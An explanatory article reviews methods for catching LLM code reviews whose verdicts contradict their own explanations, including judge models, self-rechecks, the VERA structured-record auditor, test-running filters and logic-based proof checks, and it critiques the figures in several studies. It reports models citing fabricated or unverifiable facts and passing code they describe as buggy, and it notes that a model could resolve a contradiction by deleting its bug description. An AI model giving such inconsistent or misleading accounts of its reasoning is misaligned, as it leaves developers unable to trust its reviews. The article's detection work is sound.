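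The comparison between Qwen2.5 models and versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, comes closest to testing the effect of training. Li, Yang and colleagues measured "contradictory states", in which the network's internal answer confidently disagrees with what the text has stated so far. At 32B, the share of these states rose from 7.1% in the ordinary model to 28.9% in the R1 version, while the share of steps written after the answer had settled fell from 57.6% to 37.4%. The change at 7B was small, and at 14B the R1 version had 39% fewer contradictory states per problem. A contradictory state is also not the same as a final answer that contradicts the reasoning. The training combined reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on examples and imitation of a larger model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding final answers.

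DAGVUL provides a little evidence from code. Rewarding the Qwen model only for reaching the documented conclusion didn't make its explanations worse than before reinforcement learning, but it didn't improve them much either.

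## Catching a review that contradicts itself

Developers who use a model as a reviewer usually can't change its training, but they can check each review before acting on it. The simplest check is to show a second model the verdict and the explanation and ask only whether they agree, as Jin and Chen did with GPT-4o.

### Asking a second model whether the two parts agree

The judge model doesn't need the code or the requirement, so the prompt is short and works for any programming language. But without them, the judge can't tell a real fault from an imaginary one. It also misses any false acceptance whose explanation defends the code, and it has nothing to compare if the reviewer answers YES without an explanation.

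Suppose the judge flags about 4.5% of reviews, close to the rate at which Gemini passed code while finding fault with it. Checking the 45 flagged reviews in every 1,000 would take a person nearly four hours at five minutes each. Gemini accepted 137 buggy programs in 2,948 reviews, or about 46 per 1,000. If it contradicts itself equally often when it accepts buggy and correct programs, about 6 of those 46 would be flagged. The other 39 flagged reviews would concern correct code, and about 40 accepted buggy programs would go unflagged. Half of the programs in that test were buggy, so in a project with fewer bugs, even fewer of the flagged reviews would involve one.

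The judge's own mistakes add to the load. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the consistent reviews, someone would have to read another 19.

### Having the reviewer recheck its own answer

An older approach is to have the reviewer check for inconsistencies before giving a verdict. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to examine possible bugs in the Linux kernel where code uses a variable before setting it. GPT-4 sometimes concluded that a variable might be unset even though the prompt stated a condition under which the function always sets it. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 check its answer against a list of rules and correct it before finishing.

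They tested the recheck on 40 cases, 13 of them real bugs. It raised the number of bugs their system found from 6 to all 13 and cut false alarms from 5 to 2. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the 13 bugs came from an earlier test in which the complete system had found exactly 13. If they are the same bugs, the complete system was bound to find them again.

The results of rechecking also depended on how the task was organised. When GPT-4 did everything in a single conversation, rechecking raised the number of bugs found from 6 to 11, but GPT-4 still raised 22 false alarms on 27 harmless cases. A model that rechecks its work can become more likely to report bugs without getting better at recognising them, as GPT-3.5 did when it answered the leading question.

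### Making the reviewer fill in a record

A program can't easily compare a verdict with a paragraph of prose. VERA (Vulnerability Explanation Reasoning Auditor), the system that *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* introduces, avoids the problem by having the reviewing model fill in a record with fixed fields. Its main example is a C function that removes an entry from a cache, in effect:

```c
void evict_entry(cache_t *cache, int key) {
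    entry_t *e = cache_lookup(cache, key);
    if (!e) return;
    cache_remove(cache, key);   /* removes entry e */
    if (--e->refs == 0) {
        free(e->name);
        free(e);
        audit_log("evicted %d: %s", key, e->name);
    }
}
```

The function has a use-after-free bug because its call to audit_log reads e->name after the program has freed both the name and the entry. The comment beside cache_remove is out of date, since cache_remove only removes the key from an index and frees nothing.

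A model that explained its verdict in ordinary prose correctly reported a use-after-free, but it relied on the misleading comment and put the bug in the wrong place. It wrote that cache_remove frees e and that the bug is the read of e->refs on the next line. The same comment misled a judge model into accepting this explanation. A developer who followed the explanation might move the check of e->refs above cache_remove and leave the real bug in place.

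VERA treats each piece of memory as being in one of three states: NULL, ALLOC (in use) or FREED. Allocating memory changes its state to ALLOC, and freeing it changes the state to FREED. Reading or writing memory in the FREED state is a use-after-free, and freeing it again is a double free. A leak occurs when the program loses its last pointer to memory that is still in use. The reviewing model applies these rules and writes its analysis in four blocks:

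| Block | What the model records | What it recorded for evict_entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Pointers, their starting states and the operations on memory | cache_lookup allocates e, cache_remove frees it, e->refs reads it |
| 2. Trace | Each operation in order, the path on which it runs and the resulting state | cache_remove changes e from ALLOC to FREED, then e->refs reads it |
| 3. Property checks | Whether the code breaks the rule for each kind of vulnerability | Use-after-free identified |
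| 4. Verdict | Vulnerable or safe, and the rule the code breaks | Vulnerable, use-after-free |

VERA then compares the record with the code. A parser, an ordinary program that works out the structure of source code, lists the operations on memory and finds that Block 1 omits both calls to free and the read in audit_log. Another fixed rule rejects the change to FREED because nothing in the code shows that cache_remove frees anything. A judge model looks for unsupported assumptions and should also object to that change.

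The verdict here agrees with the rest of the record, so comparing them turns up no contradiction. If the model had identified a use-after-free in Block 3 and written "safe" in Block 4, a fixed rule would have caught the mismatch without interpreting any prose.

The same rule could work on the JSON reviews in OpenAI's guide, since they contain both a list of findings and a verdict. The schema would have to mark which findings violate the requirement, because otherwise every remark about style would trigger the rule.

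### Eight kinds of error

The researchers tested VERA by damaging records on purpose. They took records from Claude Sonnet 5 that had no known serious errors, inserted one error into each, for example by reversing the verdict, and counted how often the relevant check caught it. The last column gives the range over five classes of C vulnerability:

| Kind of error | What goes wrong in the record | What checks for it | Inserted errors caught |
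|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A variable or operation is missing or made up | Fixed rules | 53–68% |
| Outside assumption | A guess about other code appears as fact | Judge model | 20–100% |
| State change | The new state doesn't follow from the operation | Fixed rules | 100% |
| Alias | Two pointers to the same memory have different states | Judge model | 17–100% |
| Incomplete trace | The trace skips an operation | Fixed rules | 59–71% |
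| Invented path | The trace uses a path that the record never declares | Fixed rules | 100% |
| Dead code | The evidence is in code that can never run | Fixed rules | 44–91% |
| Inconsistent verdict | The verdict or a claim conflicts with the record | Fixed rules and judge model | 100% |

The wide ranges for assumptions and aliases mostly reflect differences between the three judge models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large. For incomplete traces, the paper's text gives VERA a catch rate of 91.5%, but its table gives 59–71%.

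The researchers also gave the judge models the complete records and asked them to look for all eight kinds of error without fixed rules. GPT-4.1 caught 86–100% of the inconsistent verdicts and raised no false alarms. DeepSeek caught 75–94%, with false alarms on 4–10% of records that contained some other error. Mistral caught 89–100%, but its false alarm rate was 14–19%.

These results are relevant to the cheaper check, though contradictions are probably easier to see in a structured record than in prose. A good judge model can find most contradictions, but performance depends heavily on which judge is used. A false alarm rate of 15% would add about 143 reviews to the 45 that someone has to read.

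### The audit of four models

Before building VERA, the researchers had two security experts read ordinary prose explanations from four models. Each model reviewed 64 functions with a use-after-free bug and the patched version of each. The first column of figures below doesn't appear in the published table but follows from each model's accuracy and false alarm rate:

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Correct type of vulnerability named | Patched functions flagged | Both versions flagged | Responses with unverifiable claims |
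|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 69% | 16% | 49% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 56% | 13% | 38% | 33% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 64% | 13% | 46% | 42% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 26B | about 66% | 3% | 74% | 58% | 22% |

Each model flagged more than half of the vulnerable functions but named the right type of vulnerability in fewer than a quarter of those it flagged.

Several of the paper's headline figures don't match its table. The text claims that models flagged both versions in up to 80% of pairs, but the highest figure in the table is 58%. It also claims that 55–61% of the models' references to outside knowledge, such as known vulnerabilities, were false. The table gives this rate only for Sonnet 5 (61%), because GPT-5.5 cited outside knowledge in only 2% of its responses and the other two models never did.

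According to the abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. For the two GPT models and Gemma, responses that cited outside knowledge or made unverifiable claims made up at most 28% of each model's responses. Even if all of these had correct verdicts, they would be less than half of each model's correct verdicts. So the 60% figure can't apply to these three models unless it includes other fabrications that the table leaves out.

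Some of the judgements are also debatable. Sonnet 5 flagged both versions of a Linux kernel function and cited a known vulnerability, CVE-2019-6974. The researchers count the citation as false because they classify that vulnerability as a reference-counting defect, not a use-after-free. But a reference count that reaches zero too early can cause a use-after-free by freeing memory that is still in use, so the citation may be less wrong than they assumed.

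### How many verdicts contradict their records

In VERA's main experiment, six models filled in records for real vulnerabilities and their patched versions. Depending on the model, 50–69% of the records failed the check for inconsistent verdicts. In Jin and Chen's study, contradictory acceptances and rejections together made up only about 5% of reviews, even for the least consistent models.

The two rates measure different things. VERA's check tests whether each claimed vulnerability has the necessary steps in the trace, whether the reasons in Block 3 match the trace, and whether the verdict matches Block 3. Only the last test detects a verdict that contradicts the model's own findings. The researchers don't report that test's results separately, or distinguish "safe" verdicts that follow a reported violation from unsafe verdicts without one.

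Another of their experiments shows how much such a count depends on the judge. Three judge models listed every error they could find in 3,000 records, without predefined categories. They reported 152, 422 and 2,205 inconsistent verdicts, which is at most 5%, 14% and 73% of the records. GPT-4.1 reported the fewest, but the paper's table and text differ on whether DeepSeek or Mistral reported the most.

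Sonnet 5's analysis of disk_seqf_stop, a kernel function, is a clear contradictory acceptance. Its trace sets a pointer to NULL and reads through it in the next step, which would normally crash the program, but Block 3 marks the rule against this as satisfied. A judge model that wasn't given separate checks to perform found no error and wrote that the analysis "correctly describes the bug". The researchers don't show that the function can crash this way, so the bug is unconfirmed.

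VERA's warnings are also a poor guide to which verdicts are wrong. The check for inconsistent verdicts failed 64% of records with a correct verdict and 59% of those with a wrong one. In one comparison, VERA and a judge model both found errors in 91% of records, so VERA flagged at least that many, and a team that read every flagged review would read nearly all of them. This high rate also weakens another result in the paper, that VERA found errors in 98% of the 103 safe functions that all six models had wrongly flagged.

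### Does VERA expose 87% of the errors that a judge misses?

When VERA found an error in a record, a judge model that read a free-form explanation reported no error 86.8% of the time. This figure measures how often the judge missed what VERA had flagged, so it doesn't support the abstract's claim about how many of the judge's misses VERA would catch.

According to the description of the experiment, VERA and the judge also checked different texts. VERA audited the structured record, while the judge read prose that the reviewing model had written in response to a different prompt. If the prose didn't contain the mistake in the record, the judge was right not to report it.

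The published table doesn't support 87% either. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the judge and VERA both found an error in 32% of cases and disagreed in 61%. Even if VERA was the one that found an error in every disagreement, the judge missed 61 of every 93 cases where VERA found one, or 66%. The same calculation gives at most 78% for DeepSeek and 59% for Mistral. These rates are still high, but they measure disagreement with VERA, and nobody checked by hand which of the two was right.

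VERA also currently covers only five classes of memory and resource errors in C and C++, and it has access to only part of a project. Five of the six models produced a usable record at least 97% of the time, but Nemotron 3 Nano did so in only about three quarters of its attempts. The rules also have less to check when a model records very little.

DAGVUL, the training method that makes a model cite earlier steps for each inference, would also make explanations easier to check, but it requires retraining the reviewer, while VERA needs only a different prompt.

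### Running the code and the proposed repair

Another way to test a review is to run the program. Jin and Chen's Fix-guided Verification Filter does this when a model rejects code and proposes a repair. It runs the original program and the repair on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement, then decides as follows:

| Original program | Proposed repair | Decision |
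|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes with the same outputs | Change the verdict to YES |
| Passes | Fails | Change the verdict to YES |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the NO |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests, ask the model again up to twice, and keep the NO if the case remains unresolved |

The filter reduced false rejections, averaged over the five models, from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs.

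The tests probably account for most of the benefit, since the first three rows give YES when the original code passes and NO when it fails, whether or not the repair passes. A team that already has good tests could run them without a reviewer. A team without a test suite would have to rely on tests written by GPT-4o, and Jin and Chen report no results with those alone.

False acceptances rose slightly in most settings, for example from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o on HumanEval, because some buggy programs pass all the tests. Gemini's rate fell from 7.8% to 6.4% on HumanEval and from 11.1% to 10.2% on MBPP. The filter can't have caused these small drops because it can only change a NO to a YES, so they probably reflect variation between runs.

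The filter can correct a contradictory rejection but not a contradictory acceptance, because it never examines a program that the model has passed.

### Running the input that the explanation says will fail

The same idea works in reverse for acceptances. If a review passes the code but describes a fault, a script can run the program on an input that should trigger the fault. Suppose a review of sum_squares reads, "Correct. int() turns 1.4 into 1, so [1.4, 2] gives 5 instead of 8." The check takes one line:

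```python
assert sum_squares([1.4, 2]) == 8
```

The faulty function returns 5, so the check fails and confirms the bug. If the review had claimed that the function crashes on an empty list, calling it with an empty list would return 0 and disprove the claim.

Jin and Chen don't test this reversed version of their filter, and it would be hard to apply to the many explanations that don't give an input, especially those that make only a broad claim of faulty logic. For rejections, they suggest making models quote the violated part of the requirement and give a concrete input with its output. The same instruction could apply to any fault that a review mentions. Without a concrete input, a second model would have to turn the description into a test.

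The expected output can also be wrong. An automatic check that relied on GPT-3.5's expected output for cubeSum would have reported a bug in a correct function. A person, or at least a different model, should therefore work out the expected output from the requirement. Claims that a program crashes or never stops are easier to check because they don't require an expected output.

For security reviews, the test input is an attack. Chat-bison wrote that the semicolon filter doesn't check for "&&", so a script could pass "ls && rm notes.txt" to the filter and check whether the second command is still in the result, without executing it. Testing for other vulnerabilities may require an isolated copy of the system and a working exploit, which takes far more effort than reading the explanation.

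### Proving that the conclusion follows

Some faults depend on chains of events that are hard to reproduce with a single input. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) checks the reasoning with logic instead. A language model translates an explanation into simple facts, such as "the program uses this variable on line 218". Soufflé, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules, then checks whether the explanation's conclusion follows from those facts.

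They first tried this on 20 bugs in Google's internal projects where a program had used a variable without giving it a value. To explain such a bug, the facts must satisfy

uninitialized(x) ∧ flow(x, y) ∧ use(y)

which means that x has no value, its contents reach y, and the program uses y. Gemini 2.0 Flash explained each bug five times, and human readers judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. Soufflé proved 18 of the 88. When the researchers repeated the translation five times and combined the facts, it proved 36, including at least one explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs. Soufflé proved none of the 12 invalid explanations. The method is therefore reliable when it confirms an explanation, but it failed to confirm more than half of the valid ones, mainly because the translation left out facts.

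A proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the stated facts. Sistla and colleagues leave checking those facts against the code to future work. The mistaken explanation of evict_entry could pass the proof check, because a use-after-free does follow if cache_remove frees e. The proof check and VERA's comparison with the source code would complement each other.

The second experiment is closer to code review. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether 20 pairs of programs were equivalent and was wrong about 8. In 6 of these, it called different programs equivalent, and the checker disagreed each time. One pair differed only in the order of two conditions:

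```c
str[i] != 0 && i < len     /* reads str[i] first */
i < len && str[i] != 0     /* checks the limit first */
```

The first version can read past the end of the string if the starting position is too large. Gemini argued that the loops were equivalent, but the logical facts showed that they test the conditions in different orders.

The checker is also very strict, because it treats functions with different names as different. It called 17 of the 20 pairs different, including 5 that were equivalent. In 3 of those 5, it overruled a correct answer from Gemini, for example when a programmer had replaced a switch statement with equivalent if statements. A checker that always answered "different" would also have caught all 6 errors, but it would have overruled 6 correct answers instead of 3.

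The facts in this experiment came from a model's reading of the code, not from Gemini's explanation. A conflict therefore shows that two readings of the code differ, not that Gemini contradicted itself.

### Which half of a conflicting review to trust

When a review describes a bug but passes the code, either the description or the verdict could be right. The model may have noticed the bug only while writing the explanation, or the code may be correct, as it was in at least 25 of the cases where Llama did this. In the experiment by Li, Krishnan and Padman, rewriting an answer to match the reasoning hurt more often than it helped.

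A rough calculation shows when it pays to stop the code. Let p be the probability that a program is buggy when its review is a contradictory acceptance. Stopping every such program is worthwhile if

cost of a missed bug ÷ cost of stopping correct code > (1 − p) ÷ p

If contradictions are equally common in acceptances of buggy and correct programs, p is the share of accepted programs that are buggy. In Jin and Chen's data, this is about 12% for Gemini, 16% for Mistral and 22% for Llama. Stopping the code would then be justified if a missed bug were at least about seven, five or four times as harmful, respectively, as stopping a correct program. This condition is easy to meet if stopping the code means a person spends five minutes on it, but harder if a coding agent starts rewriting a correct program to fix a nonexistent bug.

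It is sensible to treat the review as unresolved and test the bug it describes. If the program fails as described on an input that the requirement allows, the code is faulty, whatever the verdict. If it handles the input correctly, that objection no longer holds, but the program could still have another bug. If nobody can work out a test input from the explanation, a person should read the code, especially when the explanation points to a specific line. A vague remark about edge cases deserves less time.

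Asking the same model to make its review consistent is a poor way to resolve the contradiction, because the model could do so by deleting the description of the bug. Any second opinion should come from a new conversation, and the original explanation should be kept.

Contradictory rejections are less urgent because the code has not been accepted. A team should still run the program against the available tests, and if it passes, a person can decide whether the rejection had any basis. If the team records how these cases turn out, it can replace the estimates of 12% to 22% with a figure for its own model and code.
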